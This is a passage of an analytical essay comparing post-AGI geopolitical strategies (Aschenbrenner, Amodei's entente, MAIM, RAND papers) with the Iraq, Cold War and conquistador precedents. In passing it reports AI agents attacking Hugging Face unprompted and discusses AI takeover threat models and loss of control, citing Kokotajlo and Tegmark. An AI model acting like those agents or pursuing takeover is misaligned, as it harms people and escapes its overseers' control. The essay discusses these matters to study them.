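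The US, Britain and France then banned Iraqi aircraft from the north in April 1991 and from the south in August 1992. In the north, Kurdish fighters controlled the ground, and after Iraqi troops withdrew in October 1991 the Kurds governed themselves. In the south no comparable force had survived, so Saddam's police and soldiers continued to rule despite the coalition's air patrols. Even the northern arrangement depended on Kurdish parties with their own aims, and in August 1996 one of the two main parties invited Saddam's troops into the city of Erbil to help it against the other.

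### Disarmed, but not believed

The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for Iraq's weapons after the 2003 invasion, worked from May 2003 to September 2004, according to the CIA's *Finding the Truth*. Arms Control Today's *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims* reports that the group's head, Charles Duelfer, told the Senate that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stockpiles and ended its nuclear programme after the 1991 war. Most of what Resolution 687 prohibited had therefore been gone for years when the US invaded to disarm Iraq.

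Iraq cheated at first, which is a large part of why nobody believed it later. The Iraq Survey Group (2004) says in *Regime Strategic Intent* that Iraq kept some missile equipment hidden until late 1991. After Saddam's son-in-law Husayn Kamil, who had run the weapons programmes, fled the country in 1995, Iraq admitted that it had hidden missiles and parts but claimed to have destroyed them itself in 1991. The inspectors had not been there and couldn't confirm this, so they became more suspicious and made their inspections more intrusive. The Survey Group later found no evidence that Iraq had kept any of these missiles. According to PBS (2004), the regime also avoided keeping written records, which made both guilt and innocence hard to document.

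Suppose the inspectors think a country is equally likely to have disarmed or to be hiding weapons, and their search would detect hidden weapons 90% of the time. If they find nothing, they should raise the probability that it has disarmed from 50% to 91%. If the country hides weapons so well that the search would detect them only 10% of the time, finding nothing raises the probability to just 53%. Iraq's earlier concealment had moved it towards the second case, where no number of similar searches that found nothing could do much to clear it.

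Saddam had reasons to leave some doubt about his weapons. The Survey Group concluded that he wanted the sanctions lifted while keeping the knowledge to rebuild his weapons later. He also wanted to look strong to his enemies, above all Iran. Admitting outright that he was weak might have satisfied the United States, but it might also have encouraged Iran.

Saddam Hussein also made use of the UN's permission to build missiles with a range of up to 150 kilometres, which let him keep his engineers employed and his factories largely intact. After the inspectors left, the engineers designed missiles with ranges of 400 to 1,000 kilometres, though none went into production. Aschenbrenner's idea of letting China keep an agreed amount of computing power has the same weakness, since the permitted work would keep together the people and machines that the forbidden work needs.

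Iraq stopped cooperating with the inspectors in 1998. They left that December, hours before the US and Britain began four days of bombing. In early 1999 American officials acknowledged that US intelligence had used the inspections as cover for spying, as Iraq had alleged for years. A state that opens its secret sites to prove that it has disarmed also shows its enemy what to target.

The sanctions were weakening as well. The Survey Group traced more than $11 billion of illicit revenue, most of it from trade deals with other governments. Companies in Syria, Jordan, Turkey and elsewhere helped Iraq buy forbidden goods, and the suffering of ordinary Iraqis turned foreign opinion against the embargo. By 2000 or 2001 Saddam had escaped many of its effects. He was slow to understand that the attacks of 11 September 2001 had changed American policy, and The Independent quotes the Survey Group's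 judgement that he let inspectors back in "far too late". They returned in November 2002 and had found no stockpiles when the US invaded four months later.

Iraq had not complied fully, and the Survey Group's evidence has limits, since many of its witnesses were prisoners who feared prosecution. Doubt about weapons was also not the only cause of the war, because some officials in Washington wanted Saddam gone whatever the inspectors found. Still, a defeated state had carried out the victors' most important demand and could not convince them that it had. They learned the truth only after they had occupied the country, seized its documents and questioned its leaders.

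Iraq after 1991 is an awkward precedent for Aschenbrenner's offer, partly because it resembles a success. Saddam Hussein's government stayed in power, gave up its most dangerous weapons and faced outside monitoring, which is roughly what Aschenbrenner proposes for China. The United States still invaded in 2003, after those weapons were gone.

### Baghdad in three weeks

The invasion began on 20 March 2003, and Baghdad fell on 9 April. About 140 American troops had died when President George W. Bush announced the end of major combat on 1 May. The US now controlled the country directly, and that month the occupation authority barred senior members of Saddam's party from public jobs and dissolved the Iraqi army. Several hundred thousand men with military training lost their income.

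An insurgency began within months and became a civil war between Sunni and Shia Iraqis in 2006. The foreign force peaked at about 176,000 soldiers between 2004 and 2009, in a country of some 25 million people. Before the invasion, the Army's chief of staff, General Eric Shinseki, had told the Senate that the occupation would take several hundred thousand soldiers. American troops stayed until December 2011, nearly nine years after they arrived, and almost 4,500 of them died. The Iraq Family Health Survey, which Iraqi ministries ran with the World Health Organization, estimated 151,000 violent Iraqi deaths by June 2006. A later household survey in the journal *PLOS Medicine* estimated about 461,000 deaths from all war-related causes by mid-2011, more than 60% of them from violence. Such surveys have wide margins of error, but even the lower figure is several times Conetta's estimate for the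 1991 war.

The occupation achieved some of its aims. American soldiers captured Saddam in December 2003, the US settled the question of his weapons, and Iraq held elections. Violence fell sharply after 2007, when the US had sent more troops and many Sunni tribes had turned against al-Qaeda. The US relied heavily on those tribes and on the Iraqi security forces, which eventually numbered about 578,000, more than three times the foreign force at its peak. The most powerful army in the world had beaten Iraq's army in three weeks, but it needed hundreds of thousands of Iraqis to hold the country. In 2014, less than three years after the Americans left, part of the new Iraqi army collapsed when the Islamic State attacked Mosul.

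This history can be read in two ways. On the first reading, Iraq supports Aschenbrenner's claim about battle but not his claim about control, since years of trouble followed each quick victory. On the second, the 1991 war provides very little evidence about control, because the coalition never attempted it. Bush and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, later wrote that marching on Baghdad would have broken up the coalition and left the US occupying a hostile country, but their decision not to try doesn't show that control was impossible. The occupation that began in 2003 was a real attempt, although the occupiers made avoidable mistakes, and it might have gone much better with more soldiers and an intact Iraqi army.

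The second reading is right about 1991, but it doesn't help Aschenbrenner much because it leaves his comparison without an example of successful control. Control was not tried in 1991 and was handled badly in 2003. The mistakes of 2003 were political, and a greater advantage in tanks would not have helped the occupiers decide whom to trust, whom to dismiss and what the defeated soldiers should live on.

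### From Iraq to China

The clearest difference between Iraq and China is that China has nuclear weapons. Iraq had none, but the Survey Group reports that Saddam believed his chemical and biological weapons had stopped the coalition from going beyond Kuwait in 1991. He may have been wrong, since Bush and Scowcroft gave other reasons for stopping. China's nuclear arsenal would be a far better reason to stop, so the comparison depends on Aschenbrenner's separate claim that superintelligence could disable that arsenal first.

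An occupation of China would need almost ten million soldiers to match the force in Iraq at its peak, relative to population. Sanctions would also be harder to impose, because Iraq depended on oil exports that its neighbours and the UN could restrict, while China makes a large share of what other countries buy. The Security Council could not pass another Resolution 687, because China would veto any resolution against itself. In 1990, as War on the Rocks explains, the Soviet Union and China let the Council act against Iraq because Moscow was cooperating with Washington and Beijing wanted to end its isolation after the Tiananmen Square killings. China also has no close equivalent of the Kurdish forces that held northern Iraq under the coalition's air patrols.

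Other features of the Iraqi case would probably carry over. A Chinese government would put its own survival first, as Saddam's did. It would also have other rivals and would not want to look weak to them. Its engineers would still know how to do the forbidden work even if they had stopped, and foreign companies would see a profit in helping them. China would probably keep better records than Iraq, which might make its claims easier to check, but it would also have many more places to hide things.

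The US would still have elections, so a later president could break an American promise of noninterference. Three successive presidents dealt with Resolution 687, and the third abandoned inspections and invaded Iraq. Chinese leaders considering such a promise would know that Saddam's government fell after it had given up most of what the resolution prohibited.

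## "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024): a coalition that offers benefits and holds superior force

Aschenbrenner's deal would let the Chinese government run China much as it liked. Four months after he proposed it, Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* described a strategy that makes hostile governments a similar offer, but Amodei also hopes that democracy will spread to their countries. Most of the essay is about health, poverty and work in the five to ten years after "powerful AI", his term for a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs in millions of copies. The strategy takes up two paragraphs in a chapter on peace and governance.

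Amodei expects AI to improve health almost by its nature, but he sees no strong reason to think it will favour democracy or peace, and he worries that better propaganda and surveillance will help autocrats. He therefore wants democracies to be ahead when powerful AI arrives, so that autocracies can't overpower them. He also wants them to use that lead to prevent human rights abuses inside authoritarian countries, which is a much bigger task than self-defence.

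### The entente, step by step

Amodei calls his plan an "entente strategy", after the title of a then-unpublished RAND paper, and describes it as his current guess at the best approach. Each of its five steps depends on an assumption about the states that hold out against the coalition, and he leaves most of these assumptions unstated.

| What the coalition does | What has to be true of the holdouts |
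|---|---|
| 1. Secures its supply chain, builds AI quickly, and blocks or delays adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment | They can't make enough good chips in time, and they don't go to war while they are falling behind |
| 2. Uses AI to gain military superiority | Their nuclear weapons no longer protect them |
| 3. Offers AI's benefits to more and more countries that support its strategy of promoting democracy | They can't make those countries a better offer |
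| 4. Isolates its worst adversaries | Isolation hurts them more than it hardens them |
| 5. Leaves them better off taking the bargain: stop competing, receive the benefits and avoid fighting a stronger enemy | Their rulers prefer the benefits to their independence, and believe the coalition will keep its word |

The inducements are the best-developed part of the proposal. Amodei spends three chapters on what the coalition could offer, including cures for most diseases and, in what he calls a dream scenario, 20% annual economic growth in poor countries. A government that stayed out would be turning down these benefits for its people.

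Some of these benefits would be hard to withhold, though. Amodei points out that mobile phones spread through sub-Saharan Africa without any philanthropic effort, and he expects much of the technology that AI produces to spread the same way. A holdout could then get many of the benefits without giving anything up. The coalition could keep new medicines from patients in hostile countries, but Amodei also writes that everyone's children have an equal right not to die of a preventable disease. Chips and access to the AI itself would be easier to withhold, but they would be a smaller inducement than the essay's account of AI's benefits suggests.

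Under the coalition's terms, countries that join support the promotion of democracy, and adversaries give up "competing with democracies". Amodei doesn't define competing. It could mean training the most advanced models, making chips, building military AI or selling any of these to third countries. A government deciding whether to accept would need to know which of these it was giving up.

### The other 1991

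Amodei writes that if the strategy works, it could optimistically lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies have the upper hand and "Fukuyama's dreams are realized". Francis Fukuyama, an American political scientist, argued in a 1989 essay and a 1992 book that liberal democracy no longer had a serious rival as a form of government. Amodei therefore means the end of the Cold War, not the Gulf War, which was Aschenbrenner's example from 1991.

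The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 without a military defeat. In August, hardliners in Moscow tried to seize power, but members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup failed within three days. In December the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus agreed to dissolve the Soviet Union. The winning side in the Cold War sent no occupation force and didn't have to find anyone to govern, because people who already lived there did.

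This makes the end of the Cold War a better precedent than the Gulf War for a strategy of change without conquest. But a victor cannot order a collapse from within. The Soviet collapse came more than 40 years after the United States adopted containment, the policy of blocking Soviet expansion and waiting, while Amodei's essay covers five to ten years. The collapse also owed a lot to Mikhail Gorbachev's reluctance to use force. China's leaders have studied the collapse closely to avoid repeating it.

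Western governments had to bargain for the specific things they wanted after 1991. The US paid to secure and dismantle former Soviet weapons. Ukraine gave up the nuclear warheads on its territory by 1996, after the US, Britain and Russia promised to respect its borders. Russia broke that promise when it seized Crimea in 2014. Russia also kept its own huge nuclear arsenal. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the country had run a secret biological weapons programme in breach of a treaty, yet Western inspectors never got into its military biological laboratories. Verification was therefore incomplete even though the old regime had gone and the new one wanted Western help.

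Amodei acknowledges that the victory of 1991 didn't last either. He writes that Fukuyama's final triumph of liberal democracy "hasn't happened yet" and that the world seems headed for a second Cold War. To make 1991 eternal, something would have to stop other countries from returning to authoritarian rule, as Russia did. Amodei suggests that democracies may be able to turn their lead in AI into a durable advantage. This would protect them, but it wouldn't necessarily keep other countries democratic.

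### Information and dissidents

Amodei treats the fight between democracy and autocracy inside each country as a separate problem. He is somewhat optimistic that AI will favour democracy everywhere if democracies control the most powerful systems. Democracies could counter autocrats' propaganda and supply information and AI services that autocrats lack the technical ability to block or monitor. He doubts they would need propaganda of their own.

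Amodei expects better health, mental health and education to reduce support for authoritarian leaders. He also argues that repressive governments survive by denying people common knowledge. Many citizens may despise the ruler but stay at home because they don't know how many others feel the same way or would join them in the street. An uncensored channel could let them find out. He imagines everyone carrying an AI version of Srđa Popović, an activist who helped to topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia and has written about how to break a dictator's psychological hold on people.

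His own chapter contains two reasons for caution. American policymakers once believed that trade would liberalise China, and Amodei says they were wrong. Many people also expected the internet to favour democracy, but he says it may help autocrats instead. His condition that the new channels be impossible to censor is meant to prevent another failure. But a government that can't block a signal can still search homes for the receiver and jail its owner.

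The Soviet and Serbian examples also depended on the police and soldiers. In Belgrade in October 2000, most of the police gave way when crowds stormed the parliament. Aschenbrenner fears that a dictator with loyal machines would not have to rely on people who might give way, and Amodei later made the same point. A dissident's AI might help him organise a million people, but their number would matter less if the forces facing them included nobody with a conscience. Free information would therefore have to undermine an autocrat before he automated his security forces.

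Amodei calls the triumph of liberal democracy "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely". He expects a long fight in which AI may at least give the advocates of freedom an advantage.

### Why a ruler might refuse

From a dictator's point of view, the two halves of the chapter conflict. The coalition offers him peace and prosperity if he stops competing, but it also gives his opponents tools to bring him down. Aschenbrenner at least promises noninterference, whereas a ruler who read Amodei's chapter would have as much reason as Saddam Hussein had to doubt that compliance would spare him.

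Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ruler has a 90% chance of keeping power if he refuses the bargain and a 50% chance if he accepts it. He values ruling the country as it is at 1 and losing power at −1, since he might go to prison. Refusing is worth 0.8 to him. Accepting is worth more only if he values ruling the richer country at over 2.6. The bargain might therefore gain him nothing even if his people gained enormously from it.

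Generals and officials who expected to do well under a new government might accept the offer without the ruler's consent. Some rulers have also negotiated their exit, as Augusto Pinochet did in Chile, where he lost a plebiscite in 1988, left the presidency in 1990 and stayed on as head of the army until 1998. A coalition that wanted more exits like that would have to offer safety to people who had committed serious crimes. Amodei writes that the strategy needs "extraordinarily wise decisions" about the balance between carrot and stick, and whether to offer that safety would be one of the harder ones.

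### After a long refusal

Amodei's plan relies mostly on the holdouts' own governments, which agree to stop competing, and on their own reformers. That is reasonable for a coalition that doesn't intend to occupy anyone, but he doesn't explain how the coalition would check that a government had stopped competing. The supply chain is an obvious place to start. A coalition that controls chip-making equipment would know roughly how many advanced chips each country can have, though not what a government did with the chips it already had.

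Amodei is even vaguer about enforcement. The holdouts eventually accept the bargain in order "not to fight a superior foe", which sounds like a threat of war. But he doesn't say whether the coalition would attack, further isolate or leave alone a state that refused for 20 years without attacking anyone. Cuba's government has survived an American embargo since the early 1960s, and North Korea's has survived much worse isolation, so any plan of this kind is likely to face prolonged refusal.

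Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei gives a reason to expect this trouble. He says that "constraints from humans", such as laws, habits and the behaviour of governments, limit what even very intelligent systems can achieve. He also says he doesn't think it is ethical to coerce individuals who refuse the benefits of AI. The chapter on governance has no equivalent discussion of governments that refuse. It also gives no end date for the coalition's advantage, though Amodei says that even a temporary one could be worth having.

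Two paragraphs in an optimistic essay can't settle all this, and Amodei doesn't claim they do. He asks readers to treat the whole essay as a prompt from which experts could produce something better, so he leaves the questions of verification and prolonged refusal open.

### Tegmark's suicide race

The main direct reply, Max Tegmark's *The Hopium Wars* (2024), appeared the same month. Tegmark, a physicist whose MIT group works on AI safety, argues that the entente strategy would harm American security whatever one thinks of China. He takes "scaling quickly" to mean racing to build AGI. If the West races, he thinks China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners on safety.

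Tegmark calls the race to AGI a suicide race rather than an arms race, because both sides lose if either builds it. He believes that developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He argues that most safety work on language models trains them not to say bad things, rather than not to want bad things. He challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan for controlling AGI. Instead of an eternal 1991, he predicts an "eternal 1984" with a machine as Big Brother.

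Tegmark's argument is mainly about losing control of the AI rather than governing rivals. If he is right, no coalition will win and be able to offer terms, but if somebody solves the control problem in time, the coalition still has to decide what to do about a government that refuses its bargain. One commenter on his post suggested that the crux is whether loss of control is more dangerous than nearly permanent authoritarianism. Amodei takes both dangers seriously, so he and Tegmark could agree on most of the facts and still disagree about racing.

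Tegmark's alternative is "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that helps people accomplish specific goals. Each country would adopt safety standards for its own benefit, as it already does for drugs and aircraft, and would forbid AGI until its makers could give quantitative guarantees of safety. He cites jet engines, whose failure rate must be below 0.0001% per hour. Once the US and China had both done this, they would have a reason to cooperate in "jointly strong-arming the rest of the world" so that companies couldn't escape to countries with weak rules.

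Tegmark's plan therefore also has powerful states imposing terms on weaker ones. He gives a better reason than Amodei does for the two strongest to comply, which is that neither wants a machine it can't control. But that holds only while both believe such control isn't possible. A government that thought it had secretly solved the problem would again have a reason to race, and the other side would need some way to find out. Another commenter objected that winning would take an agreement, not just a refusal to race, and that treaties on nuclear weapons and climate had gone badly.

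### Containment

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei describes the threat from autocracies in far more detail. Billions of armed drones might defeat any army and then follow every citizen around. AI might read all the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagreed with the government, even people who had never said so. He writes that today's autocracies are often restrained by how inhumane the people carrying out their orders are willing to be, and that machines would remove this restraint.

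Amodei also doubts that nuclear weapons would protect a country from a rival with powerful AI. The rival might find the country's submarines or blind the satellites that detect launches. Or it might take the country over through surveillance and propaganda alone, without ever clearly justifying a nuclear response. This is the closest Amodei gets to explaining how one state could rule another, and like Aschenbrenner, he describes the adversary as the one ruling.

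He proposes that democracies ban the sale of chips, chip-making tools and data centres to the Chinese Communist Party. He also wants their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". If the US and its allies achieved predominance in AI, he writes, they could "contain" autocracies and limit their totalitarian abuses. He would treat some uses of AI for repression as crimes against humanity. He also considers the stronger position that autocracy may become as unworkable in the age of powerful AI as feudalism did after the industrial revolution.

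This adds a purpose for the period after a coalition prevails, but no method. Containing an autocracy and limiting its abuses are different tasks. Suppose export controls kept China permanently three years behind the coalition. China might never be able to conquer anyone, but its technology would keep improving, and it would soon have tools good enough to watch its own people. To stop that, the coalition would have to limit China's capabilities in absolute terms, and then check what Chinese police were using their computers for.

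Amodei wants democracies to use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries", and he calls mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely illegitimate when a government directs them at its own people. He doesn't explicitly extend those limits to people in a defeated or contained country. If they apply there, the coalition would have to give up two of the tools he thinks make it possible to control another society.

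Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, gives the most detailed rules for the coalition. Members would share chips, coordinate safety rules, defend one another and reject AI-powered repression. The coalition would start with democracies, then admit any government willing to meet its standards. Amodei hopes the whole world will join. If it doesn't, the members would be in the best position to "contain and outcompete" regimes that stay committed to repression. He compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines.

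That is the Cold War approach to prolonged refusal. The coalition never has to govern a holdout, but it has to keep up the pressure until the holdout changes, which could take decades.

Amodei says that each government in the coalition would keep full authority over its own affairs, yet each would have to maintain safeguards against repression. A state can accept both by joining voluntarily, as countries do when they enter the European Union. But the EU spent years trying to discipline Hungary after it had joined, and a coalition that expelled a member would send it back to the rivals the coalition wanted to isolate. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* argues that countries with no part in writing the rules are unlikely to cooperate with them, and that excluding other countries would especially damage democracies, whose authority to make rules depends on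 letting others take part.

### Slowing down before anyone wins

By September 2026 Amodei wanted the leading companies to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he says this is because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He proposes that outside evaluators work inside each leading AI company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Loss of control, which had been Tegmark's main objection to the entente two years earlier, was now a large part of Amodei's case for slowing down.

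The three steps regulate the race while it is under way, so they don't describe what a coalition would do after winning it. They add verification, which was missing in 2024. Amodei calls the embedded evaluators the key to checking any promise to slow down, and says governments must take seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance abroad. Evaluators with an employee's access could see far more than a satellite. But Beijing would have to let them into Chinese laboratories, and would presumably want people it trusted inside American ones.

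Amodei still wants the US and its allies to stay ahead of China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he opposes any slowdown that would let China overtake them. In a sequel dated November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he supports coordinating with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", and writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first. China would therefore have to agree to slow down while it is behind.

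Critics doubt that Amodei's coalition strategy would work. The essay *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* faults him for ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look like aggression to another. In *The Race to What?* (2026), the blogger Stefan Bauschard asks how China would react if the US gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants, and how a modest lead in AI models becomes military domination when factories, energy and minerals also matter. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and DeepMind supported Amodei's proposed slowdown, but President Trump rejected it, and the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony".

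In a letter to the Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, policy adviser Lorenzo Falcucci suggests starting instead from what both sides stand to lose, as in the Cold War's Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which Amodei himself mentions. Each country in those talks could destroy the other. China would have a similar reason to negotiate over AI if it believed that an uncontrolled system threatened Beijing as much as Washington, and it could still walk away if the terms were bad. Under the entente strategy, China would receive its final offer only after losing most of its power to refuse.

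## "Superintelligence Strategy" and the RAND papers (2025): preventing a monopoly of power

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both want one side to get far ahead in AI and then make its rivals an offer. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict that the rivals would attack the leader's AI projects before the leader got that far ahead. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. The three want the great powers to use the threat of such attacks to keep one another from winning. If that worked, no government would have to decide how to rule defeated rivals.

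### Dominance with and without a nuclear deterrent

A state with what Hendrycks and his co-authors call subnuclear dominance would have a sweeping military advantage, such as a cyberweapon that could wreck a country's critical infrastructure all at once, but its rivals' nuclear weapons would still work. A state with a strategic monopoly would have overturned the nuclear balance as well. It could find hidden submarines and mobile launchers, or stop whatever missiles a rival managed to fire, and could then impose its will on the rival.

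The difference affects how much the leader could demand. Under subnuclear dominance, another country might have to put up with blackouts, lost ships and humiliating trade terms, but it could still threaten to destroy cities if the leader tried to overthrow its government. It would lose that threat if the leader had a monopoly.

Hendrycks and colleagues say little about what a monopolist would do with this power. They write that the monopolist could remake world affairs on its own terms, and that AI surveillance might make a totalitarian regime unshakable and give it more leverage abroad. They don't specify what the monopolist would demand of a beaten rival, who would carry out its orders there, or how it would check that they were obeyed. Their purpose is to explain why other governments would be frightened, and those governments could fear being at the monopolist's mercy without knowing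 its plans.

How frightened a rival would be depends on what the winner plans to do. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the arguments from the AI policy institute IAPS, counts China as "near-totally disempowered" if the Communist Party has lost power entirely or if China is no longer a great power. Britain kept its parliament and courts when it stopped being a great power after 1945, whereas the leaders of a fallen ruling party may end up in prison. China's leaders might therefore tolerate an American lead if they expected only a loss of rank, but risk a war to prevent it if they expected to lose power. The case for expecting sabotage rests partly on what the winner would do, which Hendrycks and his co-authors leave open. A leading country that could credibly promise not to interfere would give its rivals less reason to attack.

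### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and his co-authors call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They describe a regime in which rivals respond to any "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" with preventive sabotage. They think the United States and China are already in roughly this position, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage.

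"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that governments have a reason to stop a rival from building superintelligence whether or not they expect it to keep control of the system. Losing control would endanger everyone, and keeping it would leave other states at the rival's mercy. Hendrycks and his co-authors use this argument against plans like the one a US congressional commission recommended in 2024, a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Such a plan works only if China lets a rival build something that could end China's independence.

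A rival could begin its sabotage by having agents secretly corrupt a training run. If that failed, it could use malware against a data centre or its power supply, and then missiles. To keep the sabotage from growing into a general war, Hendrycks and his co-authors advise governments to make these steps of escalation clear to one another, build data centres far from cities and work towards inspections.

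The comparison with nuclear deterrence is loose in one respect, because a country that started a nuclear war would have lost its cities, whereas a country that bids for superintelligence under MAIM may lose only a project and can start another. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a monopoly would be worth 100 to a government, each attempt costs 5, and sabotage works nine times out of ten. An attempt is still worth making, because a 10% chance of gaining 100 is worth 10, or 5 after the cost. Over ten attempts, the government would have about a 65% chance of at least one success, which is all it needs. To deter it, its rivals would have to make sabotage work more than 95% of the time, or increase what the government stands to lose by threatening things it values beyond the data centre. The more they rely on such threats, the closer MAIM comes to an ordinary threat of war.

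### Policing a contest that nobody wins

MAIM covers more of the five questions than Aschenbrenner's offer to China does. Under its terms, nobody tries for a monopoly. Each government restrains its own laboratories, and its rivals' spies and hackers act if it doesn't. States verify compliance through spying and inspections. For enforcement, the ladder gives a state several options between a protest and a war, which avoids the problem Schelling saw in threatening to throw one large bomb.

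Verification is the weakest part of MAIM. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, objects that MAIM depends on states seeing one another's progress, which is harder than its proponents acknowledge. A rival may need only a better algorithm to pull ahead, and satellites cannot photograph an algorithm.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains five papers written for RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. In one, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear inspectors look for a fairly small number of unusual installations, but civilian and military AI often do the same work, so inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets to tell them apart.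 Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military AI recognisable, for example through watermarks or distinct hardware. That might help with a treaty on weapons, but MAIM requires states to distinguish a bid for superintelligence from ordinary progress, and a watermark on military systems wouldn't expose a civilian laboratory that was about to pull ahead.

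Iraq is a discouraging precedent for such inspections, because American intelligence used the UN inspections there as cover for spying. Under MAIM, the governments receiving the inspectors' reports would already have announced that they were ready to wreck the sites.

The risk of a mistake also grows with time. If there is a 2% chance each year that some government mistakes an ordinary project for a bid for monopoly and attacks it, the chance of at least one attack in 30 years is about 45%. But MAIM is meant to end eventually, whereas Aschenbrenner's limits on China have no end point. In the conclusion of "Superintelligence Strategy", economic growth and détente eventually let states develop superintelligence slowly and together, under multilateral supervision and with an agreement to share the benefits. The partners would still have to police one another after building the system, because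 any partner that secretly copied and improved it could gain a monopoly.

Only strong states could take part in this deterrence. A country that can't sabotage an American or Chinese data centre can't stop either superpower from imposing terms on it. "Superintelligence Strategy" also recommends keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors, and the superpowers would probably decide who counted as rogue.

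### Sabotage as a threat of war

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND responded in March 2025 with a commentary, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, which called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published in AI Frontiers, replies that this description fits the pursuit of total dominance, and that a state that threatens a rival's project is only trying to preserve some balance of power.

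Both sides have a point. MAIM is meant to deter, but American and Chinese companies already train stronger models every year, so a government that wants to use it has to tell its rival where to stop and by when, and promise to leave alone any project that stays below that limit. Making such demands is compellence, which is coercive even if the motive is self-defence.

In his own chapter, Karl Mueller cites the commentary for another problem. He writes that a state losing the race might be quite willing to trade its rook for its opponent's queen. If China destroyed the best American data centre and the US destroyed the best Chinese one in return, China would have narrowed the gap. The US would therefore have to threaten something worse than a matching strike, and China might doubt that the US would carry out such a threat over a data centre.

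Other RAND papers propose ways to maintain stability without these threats. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI industry resilient enough to deter attacks. This conflicts with MAIM, which depends on every project staying vulnerable to sabotage. Sturdier data centres would reduce the temptation to strike first, but they would also make it harder to stop a rival from winning, so a winner might again have to decide how to treat the losers.

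### How the Conquistadors ruled

The Modern War Institute quotes the comparison with the Conquistadors and the Aztecs from *Superintelligence Strategy*, which makes it in a single sentence about how "overwhelming" the sole owner of superintelligence might be. Hendrycks and his co-authors don't discuss how Spain governed Mexico afterwards.

Daniel Kokotajlo had discussed the comparison at much greater length in a 2020 essay, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Kokotajlo argued that all three men conquered large regions with small forces because their technology and diplomatic cunning were better than their opponents', though not hugely better, and that an AI might therefore be able to take over without an enormous lead. After readers objected that epidemics had contributed heavily to the conquests,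 he added that the lesson might hold only in times of chaos.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. The people of Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, drove him out the next year and killed hundreds of his men. He survived because Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs, took him in. When he besieged Tenochtitlan in 1521, he had about 900 Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies, and smallpox had already killed many of the defenders. Spanish technology mattered too. Thirteen small warships gave Cortés control of the lake around the city, though Tlaxcalan porters had carried the timbers for them over the mountains. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), the historian Matthew Restall lists the belief that a few Spaniards conquered the Aztecs alone as one of the seven myths.

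Spain then ruled largely through existing local rulers. In *The Nahuas After the Conquest* (1992), the historian James Lockhart shows that the Spaniards built their grants of tribute and labour, their parishes and their town governments on the existing local states. Native nobles went on collecting tribute and organising work. In 1538 a nephew of the emperor Moctezuma became governor of the indigenous population of Tenochtitlan. Tlaxcala kept its own government and won privileges from the Spanish Crown, which its nobles spent generations petitioning to keep.

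This way of ruling could also fail badly. In 1532, Francisco Pizarro and his 168 men captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa, who had just won a civil war against his half-brother. The Spaniards later crowned another half-brother, Manco, and expected him to obey. In 1536 he raised a large army and besieged them in Cuzco, and his successors held out in the mountains until 1572. Elsewhere in Peru, local lords supplied tribute and workers for the silver mines. Afonso also left some rulers in place, including the king of Hormuz, who kept his throne as a Portuguese vassal.

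These conquests are therefore examples of indirect rule as well as overmatch. They partly support the view that a technological lead could end in lasting control, since Spain held Mexico for 300 years. But the Spaniards arrived among people who wanted the Aztecs gone and already had working systems of tribute. The population of central Mexico also fell by perhaps 80% or more over the following century, mostly because of disease, which weakened resistance.

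A victor who hoped to rule China like this would need local allies, as the Spanish had in Tlaxcala. These might be a faction of the Party or some ambitious generals, and the victor would have to give them a share of power, as the Crown did with the Tlaxcalans. It would also have to avoid choosing a client ruler who would later rebel, as Manco Inca did against the Spanish.

### Where Mitre and Predd stop

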